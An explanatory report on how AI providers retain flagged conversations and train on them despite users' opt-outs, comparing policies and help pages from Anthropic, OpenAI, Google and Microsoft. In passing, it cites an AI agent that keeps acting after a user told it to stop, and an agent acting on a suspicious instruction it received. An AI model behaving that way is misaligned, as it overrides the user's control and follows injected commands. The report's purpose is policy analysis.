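# Trust-and-safety exceptions in AI providers' data retention and training opt-out policies

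## What AI providers store and what users can refuse

AI providers, the companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, store much of what people type and much of what the models write back. Each provider publishes rules on how long it keeps a conversation, whether it may train new models on it, and which employees may read it. Many providers also include trust-and-safety exceptions, named after the departments that deal with abuse at technology companies. Under these exceptions, the provider's usual promises can stop applying to a conversation if an automated system, a reviewer or a report flags it as a possible breach of the usage policy, which lists what users may not do with the product.

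Providers often change the wording of these policies. *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, from Claude's maker Anthropic, lists seven rounds of changes between December 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which governs ChatGPT, is dated 10 September and replaced a text less than four months old. OpenAI's help articles, which contain much of the detail, show the number of days since the last edit instead of a calendar date. As of early December 2026, the two companies' ordinary rules are similar but not identical.

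### One conversation, from screen to server

Suppose a woman with a free personal account asks Claude to help her write a letter to her landlord. Her browser sends her prompt (the input) to Anthropic's servers, where the model produces a response (the output), and the servers send it back. Anthropic could then discard both texts, but it stores them because she may want to reopen the chat later. The conversation now exists both as an entry in the chat history she sees and as a record in the company's own storage, usually called the back end.

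When a user deletes a Claude chat, it leaves her history immediately and, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the back end within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* describes nearly the same timetable. The chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Archiving a ChatGPT conversation doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it, and a file that the user saved to her library remains after she deletes the chat in which she uploaded it.

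In both cases, the 30 days begin when the user deletes a conversation. A ChatGPT conversation that nobody deletes stays in the account indefinitely, unless an employer's workspace has its own limit. Anthropic's help article ties the 30 days to the user deleting a chat. The company's announcement of the policy change, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), is easy to misread because it refers to a 30-day retention period for people who refuse training, as if their chats were deleted after a month.

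Anthropic states that its employees cannot open consumer conversations by default, unless the user has agreed to share the chat as part of giving feedback or someone needs to review it to enforce the usage policy. Only designated members of the trust-and-safety team get access for enforcement. Another Anthropic help article, *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, adds another group of readers. If the user allows training, a small number of staff who work on training may see the user's data after Anthropic has automatically unlinked it from the user ID.

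OpenAI lets authorized staff, and outside contractors under confidentiality terms, view consumer content only to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. The company logs each access.

The 18 May 2026 text of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) reserved the company's right to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent fraud and misuse. Programs therefore still examine text that has "no human reader", and what they find can lead to human review.

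### Refusing training

Training means adjusting a model's internal parameters on a large body of text so that its later output reflects patterns in that text. Conversations with real users are valuable for this, and providers of consumer products tend to use them unless told otherwise. In *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, the privacy researcher Jennifer King and her colleagues read 28 documents to compare the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six trained on chats by default, only some let users refuse, and some kept the data indefinitely.

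A training opt-out is a setting that lets users tell a provider not to train on their conversations. Anthropic introduced its current one on 28 August 2025 and gave existing users until 8 October to choose, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as permission that the user grants. Wheeler (2025) classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, a note for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in online terms. Wheeler wrote that Anthropic previously trained on chats only if the user had switched that on, and now may do so unless the user switches it off. Stanford HAI interpreted the change the same way.

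If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep her chats in its training systems for up to five years in de-identified form, without the details that tie them to her. This applies only to chats she starts or resumes after turning the setting on. If she later turns it off, Anthropic will leave both her old and new chats out of future training. It will also leave out any single chat she deletes. It cannot remove her words from a model it has already trained, and it does not remove them from a training run already under way.

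OpenAI's promise is narrower. Its article *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that new conversations stay out of training once a user has opted out, but it makes no equivalent promise about earlier ones. Because of this limit and the reservation for de-identified chats, a user who opts out on her first day gets much more protection than one who opts out after a year.

Rating an answer can undo a user's training opt-out for that chat. OpenAI and Anthropic both put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer and treat a press as permission to use the material. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may train on it. This feedback exception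 is distinct from the safety exceptions because the user triggers it, although she may well not know how much she is sharing.

Both companies also offer a kind of chat that they do not use for training. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* describes conversations that stay out of the user's history and out of Claude's memory, the notes that the product carries from one chat to the next. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes much the same thing, except that a temporary chat may draw on existing memories, and the user can save it, which turns it into a regular chat under her regular settings. Both kinds of chat are hidden from other people who use the user's device, but not from the provider. Anthropic keeps the conversation for 30 days by default, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

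### Business customers and programming interfaces

Companies use the same models as people with personal accounts, but on different terms. Some pay for staff accounts in products such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for Work. Others connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets the software send prompts and receive responses directly. An airline's customer-service assistant may work this way. A passenger who uses it may have no account with the model's provider, and so no opt-out to set there. The contract between the airline and the provider governs what happens to her messages.

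Under those contracts, by contrast, providers do not train on customer data by default. OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and it applies the same rule to its business, enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces. Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms did not apply to its commercial products.

Deletion differs as well. According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic automatically deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them. Claude for Work has a chat history, so it follows the consumer pattern, and Anthropic keeps chats until someone deletes them. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days by default. These can contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as the output of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories and attach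 a score. API features that have to store data to work, such as file storage, have their own, longer retention schedules.

Some customers, such as hospitals, banks, and law firms, cannot accept even 30 days of storage. With the provider's approval, business customers can get zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines it this way and adds that OpenAI staff cannot review the content. Anthropic's *API and data retention* rules it out for all consumer plans, including paid ones.

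Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, so it may hold a score for a text it no longer has. OpenAI retains images that its scanners mark as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. Anthropic does not offer the older form of the arrangement for its most capable models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors) unless it expressly agrees to do so.

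### What an exception suspends

Across products, a provider may make three promises about a conversation: it will delete the text by a certain time, it will not train on the text if the user or customer has refused, and ordinarily no human will read it. A trust-and-safety exception can suspend any of these promises without suspending the others. A retention exception lets the provider keep a flagged conversation longer than an unflagged one, at Anthropic for years instead of days. An opt-out exception lets it train some of its models on a flagged conversation even though the user refused. Both companies' access rules already provide for human review of flagged chats.

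According to Anthropic's notice about training data, users' conversations can become training material if users submitted them as feedback, if users opted in, or if the conversations were flagged for violating the usage policy. Users choose whether to give feedback or opt in, but they don't choose whether a conversation is flagged, and quite possibly won't know that it was.

Which conversations get flagged depends on whether the flag is meant to catch misuse or misbehavior. Misuse is a user's attempt to do something that the provider's usage policy forbids. Someone who asks a chatbot for a text message that impersonates a bank, in order to collect card numbers, is misusing it even if the model refuses. Misbehavior is something the model does that its developer did not want, whether or not the user broke a rule. In an example from OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, the user has done nothing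 wrong, but an AI agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task on its own) keeps acting after the user has told it to stop.

Sometimes one conversation contains both, as when the model writes the fake bank message, but often it contains only one. Anthropic's retention exception for consumers is built around misuse, since it applies to chats that the company's systems flag as violating its usage policy, which is a set of rules for users.

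Claude might cite a tenancy law that does not exist while trying to help the woman with her letter to the landlord. This kind of misbehavior is common and rather important, but she broke no rule, so there is no obvious reason to flag the chat. If she has refused training and deletes the chat, Anthropic's copy is gone within 30 days. The would-be bank impersonator also deletes his chat, in which the model refused his request, as its developer hoped. If a classifier flagged that request, Anthropic may still have his conversation long after hers is gone.

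A developer that wants to know how its model behaves with real people, rather than in tests, will naturally look at the conversations it still holds. Those kept under a trust-and-safety exception are among the few that users cannot withdraw. What can the developer learn about its model from these conversations, and how far can it trust what it learns?

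## Keeping flagged conversations longer

AI providers keep most deleted chats for about a month and can study them only during that time. A retention exception lets a provider keep some conversations longer. Such a clause has up to three parts: the normal deletion deadline, an event that lifts it (usually a flag), and a later deadline that replaces it. Some providers leave out the later deadline, so nobody outside the company can tell when a flagged conversation will be deleted.

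These clauses allow providers to keep flagged text but do not require it, so a provider whose policy says "up to" two years may delete the text after two weeks. The periods below are therefore maximums, and a developer cannot assume that everything its systems flagged last year is still stored.

### What each provider reserves

Anthropic has the most specific rule. If its automated trust-and-safety systems flag a consumer chat or coding session as violating the usage policy, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A score might estimate how likely the text is to be part of a fraud. The same limits apply to business customers. Anthropic's consumer and business articles both add that, in all cases, it may keep chats "as necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy". This exception has no time limit and does not depend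 on a flag, so Anthropic could keep flagged text beyond the ordinary two-year limit.

Under Anthropic's older rules, described in its undated *Data input controls and audit*, the company kept business prompts that might violate its policy for 90 days and flagged consumer prompts for at most two years. It kept classification scores for seven years "for all products", with no condition about flags, and another old Anthropic help article has the same rule. Today's articles give the seven-year period only for flagged content. Taken literally, this means Anthropic no longer claims seven years for the scores of ordinary chats, but it has not given another period for them. Over the same time, its limit for flagged business text rose from 90 days to two years.

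OpenAI doesn't say how long it can keep ChatGPT data when security or legal needs override the usual 30 days. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 4 June, gives the example that if OpenAI bans specific content or an account for violating its usage policies, it may keep "that data" to protect its services from fraud and abuse. A ban is an enforcement decision, while Anthropic's clause requires only a flag from an automated system. But the ban is one of several examples, so OpenAI could probably keep a suspicious chat without banning anyone.

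For the API, OpenAI logs all traffic, flagged or not, and may keep these abuse monitoring logs past the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". The logs contain classifier outputs as well as prompts, so the 30-day period and the open-ended extension apply to both. Zero data retention excludes a customer's content from the logs, but OpenAI does not say that it also excludes the classifier outputs.

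Zero data retention does not fully protect flagged text at either company. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even for customers with zero data retention, although its *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) describes a newer way of detecting misuse that is meant to be compatible with such an arrangement. OpenAI must first withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models. A provision called Safety Retention lets it do so, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then store whatever its classifiers mark as a potential violation, and its staff may read it. OpenAI does not say how long it may store this text either.

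Google's longest stated retention period applies to chats that human reviewers have read. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers its consumer chatbot, Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, and users cannot remove them by deleting their activity. Reviewers read some chats to enforce Google's rules and others to judge whether Gemini's answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, so Google can keep a harmless chat for as long as one that broke its rules.

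This makes the three-year rule only partly a trust-and-safety exception. For a developer interested in its model's misbehavior, it may well be more useful than a pure safety exception, because reviewers judge the model's answers as well as the user's conduct. Google has a separate, vaguer safety clause under which it keeps "some data" longer for purposes such as security and abuse prevention, with no maximum period.

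Gemini users can also switch off the Keep Activity setting, which normally saves their chats and allows training on them. Google then stores new chats for 72 hours, but human reviewers may still read them to protect Google, its users and the public. Google does not specify how long it keeps a chat that someone reads within those 72 hours. It says generally that reviewed chats stay for up to three years, which suggests that the longer period applies.

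Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and runs its own abuse monitoring. When the monitoring finds signs of abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. By default, an AI model reviews the sample, and Microsoft does not store the text for that purpose. Microsoft does store text for human review, which it uses where necessary, but no longer says for how long. Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's forum, pointed out that a September 2024 archived copy of Microsoft's page on abuse monitoring included a 30-day limit, and that the sentence had since been removed. Microsoft's change log for the page records the addition of AI review in November 2024 but does not mention the removed sentence.

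Microsoft also promises that customers' prompts and responses are not available to OpenAI. So if one of OpenAI's models misbehaves on Microsoft's servers and the monitoring catches it, OpenAI won't have the record that Microsoft keeps. Something similar may happen with Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, where Anthropic leaves data handling to Amazon.

| Product | What lifts the normal deadline | Flagged text | Scores | Maximum stated? |
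|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer and business | Automated systems flag the chat as a violation | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years | Yes, but Anthropic may exceed it to combat violations |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Security or legal need, for example after a ban | No period given | No period given | No |
| OpenAI, API | Legal duty, or need to protect OpenAI or others from harm | 30 days for all traffic, then no period given | Same as the text | Not for the exception |
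| Google, Gemini apps, reviewed chats | A human reviewer reads the chat | Up to 3 years | No period given | Yes |
| Google, Gemini apps, abuse prevention | Security, fraud or abuse concerns | No period given | No period given | No |
| Microsoft, hosted OpenAI models | Signs of abuse lead to human review | No period given | No period given | No |

### One deleted chat

Suppose someone with a free Claude account has a chat on 1 January 2026 and deletes it on 3 January. If Anthropic's systems did not flag the chat, it disappears from their history that day and from the company's back end by 2 February. A classifier may have scored the text in the meantime, and Anthropic's current articles contain no retention rule for that score.

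If the systems did flag the chat, the user sees the same thing on his screen as if they hadn't, but Anthropic may keep the text until January 2028 and the score until January 2033. For the last five of those seven years, the company would have the score but not the text.

These dates assume that both periods start on the day of the chat, but Anthropic does not say when they start. If they start when the chat is flagged, and a scan flagged it only at the end of January, shortly before its normal deletion, each date would be about four weeks later.

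Under the Anthropic privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, the company separates flagged text from the user's ID before training its safety models on it, but may link the two again to enforce its terms against the person responsible. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, has a copy of this version.

A Gemini chat from the same dates could be kept until about January 2029 if a person had read it. No deletion date can be calculated for a ChatGPT conversation that OpenAI kept for security reasons.

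### What a score is good for without its text

If Anthropic stored the date and type of violation with each score, in 2030 it could still count the chats its classifiers flagged for fraud in January 2026 and compare that number with January 2029. If it also stored the name of the model, it could compare one model's users with another's. Anthropic does not describe what it stores with a score, so this is the most that a developer could do with a well-kept table of scores.

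If a developer kept only the classifier scores from a flagged chat, it could not re-read the chat to learn what the model did. A prompt asking for a fake message from a bank gets a high fraud score whether Claude wrote the message or refused. A separate score for the response would help, but it would come from one classifier, and nobody could check it against the text. The developer also could not give the same prompts to a newer model to see whether it makes the same mistake.

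Once the text is deleted, the developer also can't re-grade it, which makes the counts less useful. Suppose a classifier flagged 2,000 of every million API requests in 2026, and its successor flags 3,000 of every million in 2029. The developer can't tell whether users are behaving worse or the new classifier is stricter, because it can't run the new classifier on the deleted 2026 text.

Even if the developer had tried this in 2027, with the flagged text still in storage, it could have learned only how many of the 2,000 old flags the new classifier would drop. It could not have learned how many flags the new classifier would add, because those requests were among the other 998,000, and Anthropic normally deletes unflagged API requests within 30 days.

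One remedy that needs no old text is to run both classifiers on live traffic for a month before retiring the old one, and to keep both sets of scores. That gives the developer a rough conversion rate between the old and new counts, as long as people use the model in roughly the same way throughout. Keeping scores for ordinary requests as well as flagged ones works better, because the developer can then see how many fell just below the threshold for flagging. Anthropic's old rule on scores would have allowed it to keep such scores for seven years.

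### Legal holds and child-abuse images

A provider may also keep data past its deletion deadline because of a legal hold, a duty to preserve possible evidence for a court case or an investigation. A hold covers any data relevant to the case, whether or not it was flagged. Under its European policy, OpenAI may keep subpoenaed data for as long as the legal obligation lasts, while data from a banned account has no such endpoint.

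Legal holds can preserve far more conversations than flags do, and a more typical mix of them, but the developer may not be able to learn from the conversations it keeps. When a court order in the New York Times's lawsuit made OpenAI keep data it would otherwise have deleted, the company limited access to a small legal and security team and ruled out any use beyond its legal obligations. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models also covers all traffic, but it exists for safety monitoring rather than to comply with a court order.

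Even under zero data retention, OpenAI scans the images and files that API customers submit to its main services, and keeps any image that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review it. OpenAI cites its legal duty to report such material but does not say how long it keeps the images.

OpenAI's rule for keeping flagged images applies on suspicion alone, so the company will sometimes keep an innocent picture, such as a parent's photo of a child's rash sent to a medical service, until a person has looked at it. Customers cannot negotiate an exemption, as many can from ordinary logging. The rule is also nearly useless for studying the model, because OpenAI commits to keeping the user's image but does not mention keeping the model's reply.

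### Hard cases

If a novelist asks Claude for a convincing letter from a swindler and a classifier flags the chat as fraud, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years. She has broken no rule, but Anthropic's clause applies when its system flags a chat as a violation. Neither of Anthropic's retention articles has a procedure for clearing a mistaken flag and returning the chat to the normal deletion deadline.

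Google's three-year retention period applies to the novelist's Gemini chat if a reviewer has read it, even if the reviewer found it harmless. Microsoft's procedure suits her best. An AI model usually checks the flagged text first and stores nothing, so a mistake caught at that stage should leave no copy. If a person reviews the case, Microsoft says that person can correct the classifier's decision. Microsoft also emails customers when it has confirmed abuse, and usually lets them explain.

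A developer may have good reason to keep wrongly flagged chats after finding the mistake. They are the best evidence of where the classifier goes wrong, and the developer needs the text as well as the scores to see why. A novelist whose chats were wrongly flagged would reasonably prefer deletion. The developer could ask her permission to keep them, but it would have to tell her about the flag.

It is unclear how much "that data" covers in OpenAI's European policy when OpenAI bans an account. If OpenAI bans one piece of content, the phrase presumably means that piece, but if it bans the account, the phrase seems to cover everything in it, including a question about income tax from two years earlier. Anthropic has no equivalent clause. It could keep a banned user's flagged chats for two years, but would have to rely on its general reservation about combating violations to keep the rest.

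A banned user's full history is an unusual record because it includes conversations that the classifiers missed. A developer could use it to find earlier attempts at misuse that nobody flagged and see how the model handled them. It is less clear whether this justifies keeping unrelated conversations, such as a tax question, and OpenAI's policy doesn't distinguish them from the relevant ones.

Anthropic's old help article applied the two-year limit when a user submitted a *prompt* that its classifiers flagged. The current rule refers to a flagged "chat or session", which suggests that one flagged message is enough for Anthropic to keep the whole conversation. For training, Anthropic says explicitly that the material it may use includes the entire related conversation. A coding session can run for hours and contain much of a company's source code, so one flagged message could greatly increase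 how much Anthropic stores.

Some providers work with units smaller than a whole conversation. Human reviewers at Microsoft look up individual requests by their ID numbers. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI keeps the content that its classifiers detect and leaves the customer's retention otherwise unchanged. This is better for privacy, but it can leave the record incomplete. Because the models do not remember earlier requests, a customer's software commonly resends the previous messages each time, so one stored request may contain most of the conversation up to that point, but nothing after it. If an agent received a suspicious instruction in the flagged request and acted on it three requests later, the provider may have the instruction but no record of the act.

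## Training on flagged conversations after a user has opted out

A provider that has kept a flagged conversation may want to train a model on it. If the user has opted out of training, the provider can do so only under an exception to the opt-out. Anthropic has such an exception and has widened it over time. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT contain none, but that doesn't fully rule out training on these conversations.

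### How Anthropic's clause changed

Anthropic's exception for flagged chats predates its opt-out. Until 2025, Anthropic did not normally train on consumer chats, but two undated versions of its *Privacy Policy*, both older than December 2024, allowed it to do so if a user opted in, a user reported the chat to Anthropic, or Anthropic flagged the chat for trust-and-safety review. Anthropic could use flagged chats to improve how it detected violations and enforced its rules, including by training models "for use by our Trust and Safety team". Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), in force from 17 December 2024, uses the same wording, and an early version of Anthropic's consumer terms contains a similar exception.

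Anthropic's undated policies let it train "internal generative models" as well as classifiers on flagged text. Generative models write text instead of scoring it. The permission appeared in a passage on de-identified data, which didn't specify which team would use the models. In December 2024 Anthropic reworded the passage so that the generative models, like the classifiers, belonged to trust and safety, but it didn't explain what they were for. A safety team might use one to write artificial examples of fraud for training a classifier.

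Anthropic rewrote the exception when it changed its training rules in August 2025. In ConductAtlas's copy of the policy that took effect on 12 January 2026, the exception begins, "Even if you opt-out, we will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement". It applies to chats that the user has reported or Anthropic has flagged for safety review. The stated purposes are to detect harmful content, enforce the company's policies and "advance AI safety research". This is almost certainly the August wording, because Anthropic describes its updates of October 2025 and January 2026 as minor. Wheeler reported the exception a day after Anthropic announced the August changes.

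The new clause states what Anthropic will do, while the old one stated what it may do. It also drops the limit to models for the trust-and-safety team and adds safety research as a purpose. Its reference to chats "flagged for safety review to improve our ability to detect harmful content" is ambiguous. If the stated purposes apply to the training, Anthropic may train on flagged chats only for safety. If they apply to the review, the sentence doesn't limit "model improvement", and a flagged chat could be used to make Claude better at programming. The narrow reading fits the older policies better and is probably what Anthropic means.

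"Improvement" could also mean something less than training, such as measuring a model's errors. The United Kingdom version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) uses "model training" in the same place, which removes that doubt.

Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 changed only the numbering of the exception, from (1) and (2) to (i) and (ii). A change summary on ConductAtlas incorrectly describes the July policy as expanding the circumstances in which Anthropic can train on the chats of people who opted out. The site's own side-by-side comparison contradicts this, so it is safer to use such trackers to find the policy text and then read the text itself. The version now in force, dated 10 September 2026, mainly changes the disclosures for Korea. The exception for flagged and reported chats remains, according to ConductAtlas's machine-written summary.

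### The help pages

Users who want to know what the training switch does are more likely to open a help page than the privacy policy. On its help page about storage, Anthropic promises to leave "previous or new chats" out of future training and makes no exception for flagged chats. The page's section on usage-policy violations covers only how long Anthropic keeps the text.

Two other help pages include the exception, in different words. The page about training still has the older, narrower version, but refers to models for Anthropic's "Safeguards team" instead of its trust-and-safety team. The page about sensitive data adds safety research. A user who has opted out will therefore find several different answers, depending on the document.

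| Anthropic document | What may happen to a flagged chat after an opt-out |
|---|---|
| Privacy policy, December 2024 (no training by default) | Better detection and enforcement, including models for the trust-and-safety team |
| UK consumer terms, October 2025 | "Model training" for detection, enforcement or safety research |
| Privacy policy, January and July 2026 | "Model improvement" for the same purposes |
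| Help page on training | Better detection and enforcement, including models for the Safeguards team |
| Help page on sensitive data | Better internal safety models, detection, enforcement or safety research |
| Help page on storage | No exception mentioned |

The announcements are no clearer. In the main text of the August 2025 announcement, Anthropic told users that they were "always in control" of the setting and of whether it used their data in this way. Its summary of the July 2026 changes repeated that users "can control" whether Anthropic uses their conversations to improve its models, although they can't control this for flagged chats.

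Anthropic's storage page leaves out an exception that its privacy policy contains, so a help page's silence does not settle what the policy allows. Under the UK terms, the agreement with the user consists of the terms and the usage policy, and help pages aren't part of it. But the sentence on the storage page is a promise, and a company that breaks a published promise about data can get into trouble whatever its other documents allow. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, point out that the US Federal Trade Commission can require companies both to give notice of their data practices and to follow the practices they describe. Anthropic could fix the page by adding one sentence about the exception.

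Whether the exception covers flagged incognito chats is less clear. On its page about incognito mode, Anthropic promises not to train on these chats and makes no exception for flagged ones. But its privacy policy covers "your conversations" without excluding incognito ones. On its help page about training, Anthropic promises not to use incognito chats "to improve Claude", even if the user has allowed training. Anthropic could keep that promise and still train a fraud classifier on a flagged incognito chat, because the classifier isn't Claude. On its page about sensitive data, Anthropic put its note about flagged conversations directly below the incognito promise, which also suggests that the exception could cover incognito chats.

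For business accounts, Anthropic deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless it has flagged them. This explicit exception concerns deletion, not training. The safest assumption for a consumer is that a flagged incognito chat may train a safety classifier. It is unclear whether the chat may also train Claude itself.

### OpenAI and the others

On its help page, OpenAI promises not to train "our models" on new conversations after a user opts out. Taken literally, this also rules out training a safety classifier on those conversations, even flagged ones. The only exception OpenAI lists there is for chats that users rate. On a page with the same title on its main website, updated on 13 March 2026, OpenAI mentions no exceptions for consumers.

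The privacy policy is looser. The version for Korea dated 1 April (OpenAI, 2026) describes training as one way of improving OpenAI's services, and the opt-out applies to that purpose. Preventing fraud and misuse is a separate purpose with no opt-out, and OpenAI also reserves the right to use de-identified data for research and for improving its features. OpenAI could argue that training a fraud detector counts as preventing misuse and so falls outside the opt-out. Nothing in these documents shows that OpenAI does this. It may leave flagged chats from opted-out users out of all training, or it may think it needs no exception.

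Google may have people read Gemini chats after a user has switched off saving and training, but this exception does not by itself allow training on those chats. Microsoft also lets users of its Copilot chatbot opt out. King and colleagues found that, of the six companies they studied, only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and other identifying details from chats before training.

King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out at Meta, and Amazon's policies did not address the question. A company whose users cannot opt out does not need an exception for flagged chats. Comparing only the exceptions could therefore suggest that Meta treats flagged chats less strictly than Anthropic does, when Meta may train on all chats, flagged or not.

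### What the Stanford study recorded

King and colleagues, whose study is the basis for the Stanford article on chatbot privacy, read the policies as they stood in May 2025 and added Anthropic's August change before publication. Team members coded each document by hand, using categories drawn mostly from California's privacy law, and a second member checked the coding. Their main finding on flagged conversations was that every company appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, "primarily for trust and safety investigations or quality assessments". The companies often gave vague reasons for doing so.

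The study has no category for exceptions to an opt-out. Its main table records whether each company offers a clear way to refuse training, and the entry for Anthropic is an unqualified yes. The table also lists Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as companies that do not keep chats indefinitely, although the text reports that all six companies keep some indefinitely. Presumably the table describes the ordinary rule and the text includes the exceptions, so a reader who looks only at the table will miss them.

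King and colleagues and Wheeler both write that, before September 2025, Anthropic trained on chats only if the user had explicitly opted in. They omit that the December 2024 policy also listed flagged chats and reported chats. Anthropic could therefore already train on flagged chats without consent before the August revision, which widened what it could do with them and allowed it to train on other users' chats by default.

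King and colleagues repeatedly found important facts in help articles and secondary policies that the main privacy policy left out, and they had to read six documents to understand OpenAI's rules. They add that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the smaller documents. By contrast, Anthropic's opt-out exception is worded most broadly in the main policy and the terms, and more narrowly or not at all in the help pages.

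### Feedback as a separate exception

The exceptions for feedback and flagged chats are in the same sentence of Anthropic's policy, and the wording of both has loosened. Anthropic's undated policies let it train on feedback when users submitted it "and provide us permission". By December 2024 Anthropic had removed the words about permission, so submitting feedback was enough. Under the UK terms, Anthropic may use feedback however it chooses.

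Anthropic promises not to combine feedback with the user's other conversations, and it leaves out raw files from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copied their content into the chat.

### Three uses of a flagged chat

"Model improvement" and "safety research" cover activities that differ a good deal in what they do with a user's words.

A provider can train a safety classifier on a flagged conversation. Because the classifier outputs only scores, it is unlikely to reveal private details from the conversation to a stranger.

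A provider can also train the main model on flagged conversations. It might pair a request for a fake bank message with a refusal, so that Claude learns to refuse similar requests. This also serves safety, but Claude writes text for millions of people, and King and colleagues note that language models can memorize and repeat personal data. The training also changes how the model responds to everyone, including people whose harmless requests resemble the flagged one.

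A provider can also study flagged chats without training a model on them. Staff can read a chat, count how often the model complied, or send the same prompt to a newer version and compare the answers. Anthropic's December 2024 policy listed research "excluding model training" separately and based it on the company's legitimate interests, a legal ground in European data law that does not require consent. A training opt-out therefore does not prevent such research, although deletion deadlines and limits on staff access may. This research is the most important use of flagged chats for a developer that wants to find out how its model misbehaved. The opt-out exception adds little to it, but matters when the developer wants to train on what it found.

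### The argument for overriding a refusal

Anthropic's stated justification is brief. In its older policies it described the training of models for the trust-and-safety team as "consistent with Anthropic's safety mission". Spelled out, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. A system that detects misuse needs real examples of misuse to learn from.
2. People who misuse a service have more reason than others to opt out of training.
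3. Chats from consenting users and synthetic examples, which a person or a model makes up, cannot replace the missing ones.
4. So a provider may train on a flagged chat even if the user refused.

The most plausible argument for training on these conversations is that classifiers need real examples. People who want a model to help with fraud keep changing how they ask, so a classifier trained only on last year's requests will miss some of this year's. But a flag does not prove misuse, and if a provider treats every flagged chat as a violation in training, the classifier learns to repeat its own mistakes. Having people check the chats first solves this, and the wrongly flagged ones become valuable because they teach the classifier what not to flag. However, some of the most useful training material then comes from people who broke no rule and had opted out.

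The evidence that misusers opt out of training more than other users is weak. A scammer who understands the setting has little reason to change it, because opting out won't protect him from a ban or a report to the police. Anthropic reviews flagged chats whatever his settings. King and colleagues stress that most people never change a default, and this may be true of scammers with new accounts too. But careful criminals probably switch off everything they can, and some will wrongly believe that opting out hides their chats. These may be the people a provider most wants to learn from.

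The exception matters more if people who misuse a chatbot opt out at a higher rate than other users. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot for fraud and 30% of all users have opted out. If the fraudsters opt out at the same rate as everyone else, the provider can train on the chats of 7,000 of them without the exception, so the exception would add little. If 95% of them opt out, only 500 are left, which might be enough for a common kind of fraud but would be far too few for a rare one. A provider could check this by comparing the opt-out rate among banned accounts with the rate among all accounts, without reading any chats. Anthropic's policies and announcement do not include these figures.

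It is also unclear whether consented or synthetic data could replace the missing chats. In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic asked users to allow training partly because their chats would make its detection systems more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Its December 2024 policy also lists crowd workers' data and internally generated data among its training sources. Synthetic examples can cover known kinds of misuse well, particularly now that models can produce thousands of variations on request. They are likely to be least useful for kinds nobody has thought of yet, where a few real chats may be more useful than any number of synthetic ones.

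Even if the argument for training misuse detectors on flagged conversations holds, overriding an opt-out is justified only if the safety gained outweighs the wrong of ignoring the user's choice. That is easier to accept if the provider uses the conversations only to train detectors, which is all the argument supports. Anthropic's current clause also covers "model improvement" in general and "AI safety research," which could include almost anything a safety-minded company does with a model. A defender of the clause can fairly answer that Claude also needs to recognize misuse, because its own refusals are a safeguard. In that case, Anthropic could name that use in the policy.

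The other serious objection is the lack of notice. Anthropic's help pages describe no procedure for telling users that a flag has overridden their choice. There is a good reason not to tell them at the time, because a notice would show real fraudsters which of their requests had triggered the classifier. But this doesn't justify leaving the exception out of the explanation of the opt-out setting. *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (MacRumors, 2025) reports that users opt out by turning off "Help improve Claude" in the privacy settings. A line beneath that setting explaining the exception for flagged chats would give fraudsters no useful information.

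The argument reasonably supports a clause close to the old one, under which the provider trains classifiers and other models for its safety team on flagged chats that someone has checked, but it gives weaker support for the current wording.

### Three users

A crime writer might opt out because she doesn't want her unpublished chapters used to train any model. If she asks Claude to make a stabbing more realistic and a classifier flags the chat, Anthropic may then train on the whole conversation, which could include three chapters of her novel. She didn't opt out to hide misuse, so the argument that opting out shouldn't protect misusers doesn't apply to her. A classifier would still benefit from learning that her scene is fiction, but it probably needs only the scene and her request for that.

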